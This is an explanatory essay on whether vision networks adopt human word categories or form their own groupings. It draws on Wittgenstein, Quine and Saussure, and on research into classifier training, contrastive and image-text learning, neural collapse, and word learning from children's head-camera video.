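# Do vision networks learn names for things or form their own concepts?

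## The question, and what would count as an answer

A vision network is a computer program that computes an output, often a word, from an image. Engineers set its internal numbers by training it on example images instead of writing its rules by hand. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a white dog with black spots and outputs "dalmatian". The word is right, but it does not show how the network arrived at it. The network may separate dalmatians from everything else much as a dog breeder would. It may respond to black spots on a white background, in which case it would output the same word for a spotted horse. Or it may hold several separate groups (running dalmatians, dalmatian faces, dalmatians asleep on sofas) that lead to the same word only because the people who prepared the training images gave them all that label.

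The question is whether vision networks adopt the categories of a human language or group images in their own way and have our words attached afterwards. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a widespread belief among machine-learning researchers that a network that does a human task must have developed the human concepts for it. If true, this would help explain why networks work so well, and would suggest that human concepts arise naturally from solving hard prediction problems. Freiesleben doubts it, partly because the people who believe it seldom say what it means for a network to have a concept.

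### Inside a vision network

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the strength of each colour at each point. In a vision network these numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, also called artificial neurons, and each unit does one small calculation: it multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the activation of the unit is

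a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

A unit is active, or "fires", when its activation is high. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The list of activations that a layer produces for an image is that layer's representation, or embedding, of the image. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so we can measure how close two images are in a layer. We can also look for a direction in the space that corresponds to a property such as spottedness, which is called a feature.

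In a classifier, the plainest kind of vision network, the last layer gives one score for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is the output. Training requires images with labels, meaning words or class numbers that people have attached to them. A learning algorithm compares the outputs with the labels and shifts the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error, over and over. (Other methods train on captions, or on images with no words at all.)

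A classifier of this kind is trained on images labelled with class numbers, and a table outside the network pairs each number with a word, so the network never receives the word "dalmatian". If someone swapped the entries for "dalmatian" and "teapot" in that table, the weights would not change, but the program would print "teapot" under pictures of dalmatians. The people who labelled the images therefore gave the network a grouping, by deciding which photographs share a number, rather than names in any ordinary sense. Whether the network reproduces that grouping internally or only outputs the right number is a separate question.

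### Language as a list of names

The question of whether a network has learned names for things draws on a view of language much older than computers. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, took his version of this view from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine recalls that when he was learning to speak as a child, his elders named an object and moved towards it, and he grasped that the sound stood for the object. On this view, words name objects and sentences combine the names, which leads easily to the idea that a word's meaning is the object it stands for. Labelled photographs fit this view closely, and Wittgenstein remarks that "naming something is like attaching a label to a thing".

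Part of Wittgenstein's complaint is that Augustine's picture of language covers too little. It fits a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" to an assistant who fetches the stone, but not the word "five" on a shopping slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper counts up to five and takes out an apple at each number, and no object called "five" is involved. His objection about pointing matters more for vision networks. If someone points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the definition is exact, yet the hearer may take "two" as the name of this particular group of nuts. The speaker can add that "two" is a number, but that helps only a hearer who already understands "number". Similarly, "This is the king", said of a chess piece, tells a person how to use the piece only if that person already knows what a piece in a game is. Pointing teaches a word when the learner already understands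 what role the word will have. In Wittgenstein's view, Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country with a language of its own and needed only the local words.

One could reply that the learner needs no language, only a correct guess at whether the teacher means the shape, the colour or the number. Wittgenstein answers by asking what makes pointing to the shape different from pointing to the colour. People do various things when they attend to a shape, such as tracing the outline with a finger, but none of these occurs every time, and a learner could watch them all and still understand the word differently. The learner's later use of the word shows how he or she understood it.

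Unlike the hearer with the nuts, a classifier gets thousands of examples, which rule out some misreadings. If the dalmatians in the training images run, sleep and stand in the rain, a network that ties the label to one posture will make errors, and training will correct them. But the label could still mean anything that all the examples have in common, which may be an accident of how the images were collected. Freiesleben describes a case, first published in 2016, in which a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Training on more varied images can often fix this kind of fault once somebody has noticed it.

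A second difference is that the engineers decided in advance that every image belongs to exactly one class on the list and that picking the class is the whole task. When a classifier outputs "dalmatian", it does roughly what the pupil does in an exercise Wittgenstein describes, where the teacher points to a stone and the pupil says the word. He calls such exercises "processes resembling language". For a large class of cases, he equates the meaning of a word with its use in the language. By that standard, a classifier has very little of the meaning of "dalmatian", since it has only one use for the word.

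### Rabbits, rabbit parts and sheep

More examples would help in Wittgenstein's case, because after seeing two chairs and two people, hardly anyone would still think that "two" names a group of nuts. In 1960 W. V. Quine constructed a case in which further examples don't help. A linguist studying an unknown language notices that its speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view, and writes down "rabbit". But the word could equally well apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, and pointing at any one of these is also pointing at the others. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "the same", and he can always adjust that translation to fit any of the readings. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, restates the argument as the claim that one can reassign what "rabbit" refers to in these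 ways without much effect on which sentences count as true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains the general method, which uses a proxy function. The function pairs every object x with a stand-in f(x), and every predicate P is replaced with a predicate P* that is true of f(x) exactly when P is true of x. The stand-in for a dog could be all of space and time except the dog. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its overall import, and nothing a speaker says or does can show which scheme is right. Some philosophers find this absurd, or take it for an extreme scepticism about whether people ever understand one another; the encyclopedia cites John Searle for the criticism and Dagfinn Føllesdal for a reply. Quine judged communication successful if conversation was smooth and reactions were predictable, and the argument doesn't threaten either.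 He denied only that a further fact about reference lies behind them.

Quine's argument helps separate the doubts about vision networks that an experiment could settle from those that no experiment could. We can test whether a network responds to the spots or to the dog by showing it a spotted horse, or a dalmatian puppy too young to have spots. No such test can show whether its output is about dogs or stages of dogs, but it would be unreasonable to hold that against the network, since Quine's argument applies to people as well. He also distinguished naming from referring. A child who says "Fido" at the sight of the dog may only be responding to the sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that reference requires the capacity to pick out the same object again over time and in changed circumstances, as in the thought that if a dog is barking, that same dog is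 hungry. A classifier that handles one photograph at a time has no task in which this capacity would make a difference.

Wittgenstein and Quine ask how a word gets attached to a thing. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure questioned whether things are already divided up before words attach to them. Saussure (1916), in *Course in General Linguistics*, a book compiled from lecture notes after his death, objects to the view of language as a list of names because it assumes that ready-made ideas exist before words. On his account, a linguistic sign joins a concept to a sound pattern, and the bond is arbitrary, since nothing about an ox favours the French *bœuf* over the German *Ochs*. The concept in turn gets its limits from the neighbouring words. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat. English "sheep" can mean the same animal but has a different "value", in his term, because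 English has "mutton" for the meat. If French had no verb *redouter* ("dread"), *craindre* and *avoir peur* would take over its content. German has *mieten* for what a tenant does and *vermieten* for what a landlord does, while French uses *louer* for both. Saussure argues that if words stood for concepts that existed beforehand, each would have an exact equivalent in every other language, and many do not.

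A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the range of images a label covers depends on which other labels the designers included. If they removed "dalmatian" from the list and retrained the network, it would assign the spotted dogs to a similar class, perhaps "dog" or "pointer".

Saussure went further and held that thought without language is a shapeless mass: "There are no pre-existing ideas". His examples show only that languages draw some boundaries in different places. A French cook who uses the single word *mouton* for both can still tell a sheep from its meat. For the stronger claim, he relies mainly on what he says philosophers and linguists have always agreed on. If networks that learn from images without words form stable and useful groups in their representations, then at least some grouping is possible without language, though this would not show that the same is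 true of human thought.

### Four claims that can come apart

The question whether networks learn our categories mixes at least four claims:

1. The network outputs our words correctly.
2. Its internal groupings follow our words.
3. One internal part answers to one word.
4. The groupings match divisions in the world.

Correct output is the easiest to check: run the network on labelled images that it did not meet in training, and count. It is also the least informative about the inside. If the scoring rule treats every mistake alike, so that taking a leopard for a cheetah costs as much as taking it for an elephant, then the best possible classifier is the one that outputs

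arg max over y of P(Y = y | X),

the label y with the highest probability given the image X. The formula mentions only images and labels. It is silent on the route from the one to the other, and there may be many routes. Freiesleben imagines a network that separates sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape of the object, which defines the class. It could use pleats and shoelaces, which people also use as clues, or a texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable clue that people ignore, or some accident of the particular collection such as a background colour. On a test set from the same source as the training images, all of these might score well.

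Whether a network's internal groupings follow our words is a question about its representations. They follow our words if images that fall under one word lie close together in some layer and apart from the rest, even when the usual clues don't appear together, as with the spotless puppy. A network can meet this test without producing correct labels, since one trained on images alone has no words to output and may still keep breeds apart. Correct labels are also not enough to show it, because a network can produce them while its groups are quite different from ours, as with the wolves in the snow.

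Even if the groups do match, the network may have no single part that corresponds to "dalmatian". For example, a layer with two units, each either on (1) or off (0), could represent dalmatians as (1, 1), poodles as (1, 0), huskies as (0, 1) and beagles as (0, 0). These patterns separate the four breeds perfectly, but neither unit corresponds to a single breed. The first is on for dalmatians and poodles, and the second for dalmatians and huskies. Conversely, a network could have a unit that is active only for dalmatians even if its other groupings bear no relation to our vocabulary.

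A match between a network's groupings and divisions in the world is the hardest to establish, because agreement with labels is only agreement with the people who wrote them. A network that separated sheep from mutton would be following a distinction made in English and in cooking, but not in zoology. Philosophers use the term natural kinds for groupings that would exist whatever people wanted, such as the chemical elements. A network could match a natural kind that nobody has named, or perfectly match our use of a word like "weed", which doesn't pick out a natural kind.

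### When a part of a network represents a concept

Testing claims about the inside of a network requires saying what it is to have a concept. Freiesleben avoids the dispute over what concepts are and relies on two things they do. First, a concept applies to some objects and not to others. The Munich metro and the London metro, for example, both fall under "metro". Second, a concept enables its owner to carry out certain tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. If she manages positive numbers but fails with negative ones, she may have learned it only in part. Together these give a workable definition, that a concept is whatever lets a system sort cases by whether they fall under it and use that sorting in a task. Conceptual structure is a separate matter and covers how concepts relate to one another: which are close, which contain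 which, and which can combine.

Freiesleben says a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. He uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say the variable m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, which does not imply a mental image.

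The two conditions can come apart in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let one unit be on for spots, another for dog shapes, and a third, call it D, for dalmatians and nothing else. The network outputs "dalmatian" when

0.6 × spots + 0.6 × dog shape + 0.02 × D

is greater than 1. A dalmatian switches on all three units and scores 1.22. Delete D and the score is 1.20, so the output stays the same. D is active for every dalmatian and does next to nothing, which means that it meets the condition of coactivation and fails the condition of functional role. Anyone who only looked at which images make D fire would have called it the dalmatian unit. Something similar happens in real networks: Freiesleben cites work from 2019 in which removing units that seemed meaningful had little or no effect on performance, and he doubts that single units generally meet both conditions.

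The same small network shows a gap in the conditions as he words them. The spots unit is on for every dalmatian, and without it a dalmatian scores only 0.62, so the network can no longer output the word. The unit therefore passes both tests for "dalmatian", although it is also on for ladybirds and dice. A fair test also has to check that the part stays off for things that are not dalmatians.

Removal can also mislead by making important units look unimportant. If two identical units, each with a weight of 0.45, replace the spots unit and D is left out, a dalmatian scores 1.5. Removing one of the two lowers the score to 1.05, and the output is still right. Removing both lowers it to 0.6, and the network no longer gives the right output. Neither unit seems to matter when tested alone, although the network needs at least one of them. Freiesleben's definition covers this case because a "part"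 can be a single unit or a combination of units. If removing one unit doesn't change the output, the experiment shows only that the network can do without that unit.

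## What labels, captions and images alone each teach a network

Every training method changes a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output falls short of what the engineers want. If a distinction does not affect the loss, the method does not directly train the network to make it, although the network may learn it as a by-product. So to find out what a network could have learned from human language, we can start with what enters the loss.

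### Labels

In supervised training, the softmax function turns a classifier's scores for the K classes, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the labels compete, and one can rise only if others fall. The correct answer comes as a one-hot code, a list of numbers y₁ to y_K with a 1 in the place of the right class and 0 everywhere else. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

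L = −(y₁ log p₁ + … + y_K log p_K).

All but one of the terms are zero, so L is just −log of the probability that the network gave to the right class.

Class labels mark images only as "same" or "different". For example, a network might give a photograph of a dalmatian scores of 2 for dalmatian, 1 for terrier and 0 for teapot. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If the terrier and teapot scores trade places, the network rates the dog as more like a teapot than a terrier, but the loss is still 0.41. The label codes for the three classes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two are √2 apart, so in this code a dalmatian is as far from a terrier as from a teapot.

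The loss also doesn't determine which part of the picture the network uses, as with the wolves in the snow. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and used software to fill the holes with plausible background. Six networks still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The objects matter far more, since putting them on a blank or noisy background lowered accuracy by only 12 to 16 percentage points.

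### Images alone

Self-supervised training replaces the label with a puzzle that engineers can generate from the images themselves. In SimCLR, a method that *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch. It cuts out a random piece and resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. The network turns each view into a vector, and a small extra network maps that vector into the space where the loss compares views. For a view i whose partner from the same photograph is j, the loss is

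−log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ],

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly small differences count. This is cross-entropy again, but the "classes" are the other views in the batch, and the right answer is the one that came from the same photograph.

In effect, every photograph is its own class. The loss pushes apart two photographs of the same dalmatian, just as it does photographs of a dalmatian and a teapot. Yet dalmatians can end up close together, because the same weights compute all the vectors, and two pictures that look alike under every crop and colour change are hard to separate.

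DINO, a method from 2021, doesn't push the outputs for different pictures apart. Two networks of the same design, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different views of one picture, and training adjusts the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Extra steps keep the two networks from giving the same output for every picture.

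Neither procedure uses words, but people make several choices that give the network some of the guidance words would. One is how to alter the images. If two views with different colours must get similar vectors, training encourages the network to discount colour, which helps it recognise cars but makes it harder to tell lemons from limes. By scrambling the colour, the engineers partly settle Wittgenstein's question of how a learner could know whether the teacher means the shape or the colour. The choice of alterations has large effects. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), SimCLR needs several alterations in combination to learn effective representations, and contrastive training of this kind gains more from strong alterations than supervised training does.

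Cropping also depends on people's habit of pointing the camera at one object, so that two crops of a typical photograph show parts of the same thing, such as a dog. In a frame from a street camera, one crop might show a bus and the other a tree, and the loss would still train the network to represent them similarly.

People also chose the images. Researchers often run self-supervised training on ImageNet with the labels removed. But ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, then searched the web for pictures under those words and paid people to check the results. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so even without labels, a network trains on images in which dogs are extremely common and usually in the middle of the picture. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, draws on a much larger pool of web images, but its makers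 selected many of them because they resembled pictures in existing collections, including ImageNet.

### Captions

Image-text training uses the words that people have already put next to pictures. The best-known system is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Its makers gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors of length 1 in the same space. For a batch of N pairs, with image vectors u₁ to u_N and text vectors v₁ to v_N, the loss as *DiffCLIP* (2025) sets it out uses the scaled similarities S_ij = u_i·v_j/τ. One half of it is

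L_image = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij) ],

which measures how well each image picks out its own caption. The other half has the same form with images and captions exchanged, and the full loss is the average of the two.

Suppose that a batch contains three pairs, and that the similarities before scaling are as follows.

| | "a dalmatian on a sofa" | "a terrier on a sofa" | "a blue teapot" |
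|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dalmatian | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| photo of the terrier | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| photo of the teapot | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

CLIP's temperature at the end of training is 0.01, according to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), so we multiply every entry by 100. The first row becomes 30, 28 and 22. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88 for the right caption, 0.12 for the terrier's and 0.0003 for the teapot's, which gives a loss of 0.13. For the terrier photograph, the right caption has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The teapot's loss is below 0.001. The average loss over the rows is 0.147. The average over the columns, which match captions to images, is also 0.147, so the loss for the batch is 0.147.

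Almost all of the loss comes from the two dogs. The next change to the weights will therefore mostly move each dog photograph's vector towards its own caption's and away from the other dog's caption, and will hardly move the teapot's. In a batch with one dog and two pieces of crockery, the word "dog" would be enough to pick out the caption, and recognising the breed would barely reduce the loss. If two owners both write "my dog", the two captions have identical vectors, so neither can get a probability above one half, and the loss for each photograph stays at 0.69 or more however well the network separates the breeds.

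*CLIP with Quality Captions* (2024) writes this loss as a cross-entropy with a one-hot code over the captions in the batch. As in supervised training, the target marks one answer as right and all others as equally wrong. But unlike a class number, a caption is made of words that other captions can share. The captions "a dalmatian on a sofa" and "a terrier on a sofa" have four words in common, and the same weights turn both into vectors, so the similarity between the captions can bring the vectors of their images closer together.

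### When the labels win

Engineers usually keep training a classifier after it gets every training image right, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.9 still has a loss above zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in 480 networks of three designs on seven collections of images. As training continued, the vectors in the last layer before the scores shrank towards the average of their class. The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles. The weights for each label lined up with the average of its class, and the network came to pick the class whose average was nearest. They call this process neural collapse.

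A short calculation gives the angle. Take K vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same cosine c between any two. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, which must be zero, so

c = −1/(K−1).

With K = 3, the cosine is −0.5, so the class averages point 120 degrees apart. With K = 1000, it is −1/999, and the angle between any two class averages is about 90.06 degrees. The one-hot codes have exactly this arrangement once we subtract their average. For K = 3, the code (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its cosine with either of the others is −0.5. In full collapse, the last layer is therefore a rotated and rescaled copy of the label code.

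Such a layer would hold only a list of names. Swapping the positions of dalmatians, terriers and teapots would not change any of the distances between classes. The network could still sort images correctly, so by the working definition it would have concepts at this layer, but it would have no conceptual structure, because no class would be nearer to one class than to another. Papyan and colleagues point out that the network would then be no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than any other.

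Several mathematical papers have derived neural collapse by treating the last-layer vectors as free variables that training can place anywhere. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that such proofs don't use the images at all, so the labels alone determine the result. A real network has to compute its vectors from pixels, and it collapses only partly. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original measurements the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them is about 0.0001 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 for ImageNet. The last layer also needs at least K−1 dimensions to space K classes equally (*Neural Collapse by Design*, 2026). ResNet-18, a common small network, has 512 units in that layer, too few to space 1,000 classes equally.

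Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not occur on test images, and that in several settings networks that collapsed more in training did worse on new tasks. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found collapse on both test images and new classes.

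### The structure that survives

Yang and colleagues tested how much of the images' own structure remains after collapse by training a network on labels that cut across that structure. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and merged unrelated classes in pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels showed neural collapse by the standard measures, with five tight clusters. But tiny differences within each cluster still separated the two original classes. The researchers split each cluster in two without using labels, trained a simple classifier on the ten groups, and matched the groups to the original classes in whichever way fit best. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the test images, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

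This is an extreme version of Saussure's example of *mouton*, a word French cooks use for both sheep and mutton without confusing the two. The network kept apart two very different things that shared one label, and the separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images. In the reverse experiment, where each class received two labels at random, the vectors first formed ten groups, and traces of these remained after training had pushed the vectors towards twenty.

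How much of the finer grouping within a label survives training depends on which classes share the label. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which contain five related classes each, bicycles and motorcycles blended together, as did crabs and lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the two-wheelers. This finer grouping appeared in ResNet and DenseNet designs but not in VGG, an older one, and it varied with the training settings. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that in supervised contrastive training, a hybrid in which all images with the same label count as matching views, the network learned some subclasses early and later unlearned them. So training on labels can erase finer groupings, though it often doesn't.

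Ordinary classifiers learn in a similar order. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and scored their answers by broad WordNet group: 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 others. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the data, compared with 64 for three random groups of the same sizes. The training labels did not include the broad groups. But a network that mistakes a dalmatian for a terrier still gets the broad group right, and it makes that kind of error because the two look alike.

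Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes inside the network with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first 5 passes through the training data, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. They think it declined because the labels treat every pair of classes as equally different, and further training pushed the network's distances toward that equal spacing.

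Trained classifiers nevertheless keep some hierarchy. Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues extract it from the class scores alone in *From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024). Their program rules out a class, finds which other class the network would assign most of its images to, and merges the two, so "dog" might be merged with "cat". It repeats this until it has a tree. On an ImageNet classifier, the procedure recovered parts of WordNet. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) measured how widely a CIFAR-100 classifier's errors spread over the levels of the official class tree. The entropy of this spread was 0.576, against an average of 0.632 for 1,000 trees of the same shape with the classes shuffled. The difference isn't large, but it is far too consistent to be chance.

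Bersch and colleagues examined the label weights in ten trained ImageNet classifiers. Under full neural collapse, these weights would all be equally far apart. Instead, "hen" had other birds as neighbours and "holster" had weapons. The exact order of neighbours differed between networks, but the broad groups recurred. These groups may partly reflect shared backgrounds, such as the grass on which both hens and other birds appear. When a network saw only the background and chose the wrong label, about a quarter of those wrong labels were among the 25 nearest neighbours of the right one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

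Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, offer preliminary evidence that collapse may hide unevenness between classes even when it is nearly complete. In networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each, trained on four standard collections, they measured how strongly the last-layer units rose and fell together for each class. The distances between these correlation patterns stayed very unequal while the class averages approached equal spacing. This is weak evidence that concepts survive collapse. Many units were silent for some classes but not others, which inflated the distances, though the distances still rose late in training after a correction for this. The patterns were also unstable. Before the correction, two random halves of one class differed by 26% to 72% as much as halves of different classes. The researchers also did not test whether classes with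 closer patterns were closer in meaning.

### What could have come from language

People set a classifier's boundaries when they choose its labels. Their list requires the network to separate a hundred kinds of dog but lets it treat all teapots as one, and people with another language or trade would have chosen a different list. The labels can't teach the classifier that a dalmatian is a dog, because one-hot codes don't encode relations between classes. If it puts dalmatians near terriers, it does so because of what the photographs have in common, which may include a lawn in the background. Consistent with this, Bersch and colleagues found that the names of the ImageNet classes had different neighbours in CLIP's text network than the classes had in the classifiers' weights.

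A network trained on images alone is given no category boundaries, and language can influence it only through the choice of pictures and of alterations such as cropping and blurring. If its vectors for dalmatians form a group, the word "dalmatian" contributed at most by bringing those pictures into the collection. The network cannot learn distinctions that leave no trace in a picture. One example is Saussure's distinction between *mieten* (to rent from someone) and *vermieten* (to rent to someone), since a person pictured in a doorway could be the tenant or the landlord.

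Image-text training could teach a network even that, if enough captions mention it. It is also the only one of the three methods that puts the pairing of words with pictures inside the network. CLIP has no separate table of names like a classifier's, so swapping "dalmatian" and "teapot" would require changing the text network or retraining on altered captions. But CLIP learns from language only what helps it match captions with images. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" contain the same words, and a network that ignored their order would do no worse in training unless both captions appeared in the same batch, which hardly ever happens in a random sample from the internet.

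## Learning words from a child's point of view

Image-text training works partly because people write captions to describe pictures, but much of the speech around a small child does not describe what the child is looking at. A parent may talk about dinner while the child stares at a shoe. Several research groups have nevertheless trained networks on video and speech recorded by cameras that young children wore on their heads. Their experiments help to show whether words form a learner's categories or attach to existing ones.

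### Gathering a meaning from many occasions

A child who hears "banana" in a busy kitchen can't tell from that occasion alone whether the word means the fruit, the table or the peeling. According to the theory of cross-situational learning, the child can instead keep track, over many occasions, of what tends to be present when somebody says the word. If a banana is often there, the child can treat those bananas as examples of what the word might mean (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*).

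Simple counting would often give the wrong answer. Suppose a child hears "ball" 100 times, with a ball in view on 10 of those occasions and the floor in view on 60. The floor has the higher count. But the floor is in view during 60% of all speech, whatever the topic, and a ball during only 2% of it. A better measure compares how often a thing is present when the word occurs with how often it is present in general:

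log [ P(thing in view | word) / P(thing in view) ].

This is log(0.10/0.02), or 1.6, for the ball and log(0.60/0.60), or zero, for the floor. The contrastive loss used in CLIP favours the same comparison. A picture of bare floor fits an utterance about a ball no better than it fits the other utterances in the batch, so tying "ball" to floors does not lower the loss.

Adults and children can learn words this way in laboratory experiments. Frank and colleagues describe the evidence from everyday scenes as more mixed, and psychologists disagree about whether learners keep several candidate meanings in mind or hold one guess until it fails. The theory also suits nouns better than verbs. Early computer models of the theory did little to settle these disputes because researchers gave them scenes as lists of symbols. For example, a model might receive the words "look", "a" and "ball" with the symbols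 BALL and SHOE. The researchers had already divided the scene into objects, which is a large part of what a child has to do.

Statistics of this kind also don't solve Quine's rabbit problem, since a rabbit's ears and fur are in view whenever the rabbit is. Many psychologists think that children make assumptions that rule out meanings like "ears" or "fur". One is the whole-object constraint, described by Ellen Markman and others, which is that a new word names an entire object rather than its parts, colour or material. Markman also described mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. Another assumption is that names for objects follow shape. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name and asked which other objects had that name. The children mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when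 the size or material was different.

Ordinary vision networks don't have these assumptions built in, and many rely on texture where people use shape. If a network can still learn words from video filmed from a child's point of view, either those words can be learned without the assumptions or something in the training has the same effect.

### One child's head camera

The first large test used SAYCam, a collection of more than 500 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. In the 2024 *Science* paper *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) on 61 hours of video from one of the children.

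In the first stage of training, the vision network learned from the child's video alone, using the self-supervised method DINO. In the second stage, the researchers froze the network's weights, added a single trainable layer on top, and gave each word a trainable vector. They represented an utterance as the average of its words' vectors, so word order had no effect. Contrastive training then matched about 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances, much as CLIP matches images with captions.

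The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants, in which a child hears a word and the experimenter records which picture the child looks at. CVCL received a word and four frames, and its answer was the frame whose vector was closest to the word's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Vong and Lake (2025) report in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* that CVCL scored 61.6% on 22 categories from the child's surroundings. CLIP, which was trained on far more data, scored only 66.7%. Some of the categories are hard to tell apart in home video, since a frame labelled "hand" may also show a lot of floor.

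The model did less well outside the child's home. A common test of this uses photographs of single objects on a white background, which Talia Konkle and colleagues collected for research on human memory. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) retrained CVCL and measured 34.3% accuracy, slightly above chance, on the 65 Konkle classes whose names occur in the child's recordings.

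One child's surroundings might also have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake therefore used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three SAYCam children and trained separate models for each child. On 41 categories that all three children had seen and heard named, the best scores were 51%, 49% and 43%. Vong and Lake watched some of the third child's videos and found that the parents often talked to each other about things not in view, which may explain the lower score.

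Their other experiments help narrow down what limits these models. For the first child, training on about 3.5 times as much data as Vong and colleagues used raised accuracy on the original 22 categories only from 61.6% to 63.2%. More elaborate language networks, which can take word order into account, gave no consistent improvement either. The limit could instead be the vision network, or how rarely people talk about what the child can see.

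### Better vision and more relevant speech

Frank and colleagues tested both possibilities on a much larger collection, BabyView. Its 2026 release contains 2,701 hours of head-camera video from 51 children. The team used the 2,441 mainly English hours, from 48 children. They matched each utterance with the frame nearest its midpoint, which gave 1.69 million pairs.

The researchers separated learning to see from learning words. They took vision networks of three sizes, from 22 million to 304 million weights, and trained two versions of each without any words, using DINOv3, a later member of the DINO family. One version learned from about 1.7 billion curated internet images, the other from 9.7 million frames of the children's video. The researchers then froze all six networks and trained word vectors and a connecting layer on the children's video and speech, using the same contrastive loss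 for each network. The loss compared each utterance with 16 regions of the frame and used the region that matched best, so a word could be linked to one part of the frame.

On 60 classes of Konkle photographs, the model with the largest internet-trained vision network chose the right picture 81.6% of the time. Models with vision networks trained on the children's video were clearly above chance once they had enough data, but they scored far lower at every amount of training. The models learned words from the same speech by the same method, so the difference must come from the vision networks.

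Konkle's photographs may favour the internet-trained networks because the photographs look like pictures from the internet. Frank and colleagues therefore built a second test from BabyView frames, taken from non-English videos that they had left out of the word training. The internet-trained networks still did better, even though the scenes were more familiar to the children's-video networks.

Another result complicates this explanation. Frank and colleagues also checked whether the vision networks could sort the Konkle photographs without words. They averaged the vectors of each class and tested whether a photograph was closer to the average of its own class than to those of three others. All six networks scored almost perfectly. The test is easy, partly because each photograph contributed to the average of its own class. Still, the networks trained on children's video did group cups with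 cups when each cup stood alone on a white background. They were much less useful when the word "cup" came with a frame of a cluttered table. To learn the word from such frames, a model needs the cup's vector to be close to those of other cups and different from those of everything else on the table.

The second possible limit was the speech. Frank and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that takes images and text, to rate how strongly each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. By these ratings, about 10% of the pairs had speech that referred to something visible. People who checked 1,500 frames mostly agreed, though their judgements suggest that the true share is nearer 16%. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to measure how well utterances matched their frames in an earlier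 release of BabyView, and found a close match in 12.6% of utterances, ranging from about 8% in some families to 16% in others. This measure has a flaw for research on infants, because some of the best matches came from picture books that a parent was reading aloud, where the printed words in the frame were the same as the spoken ones, and an infant can't read them.

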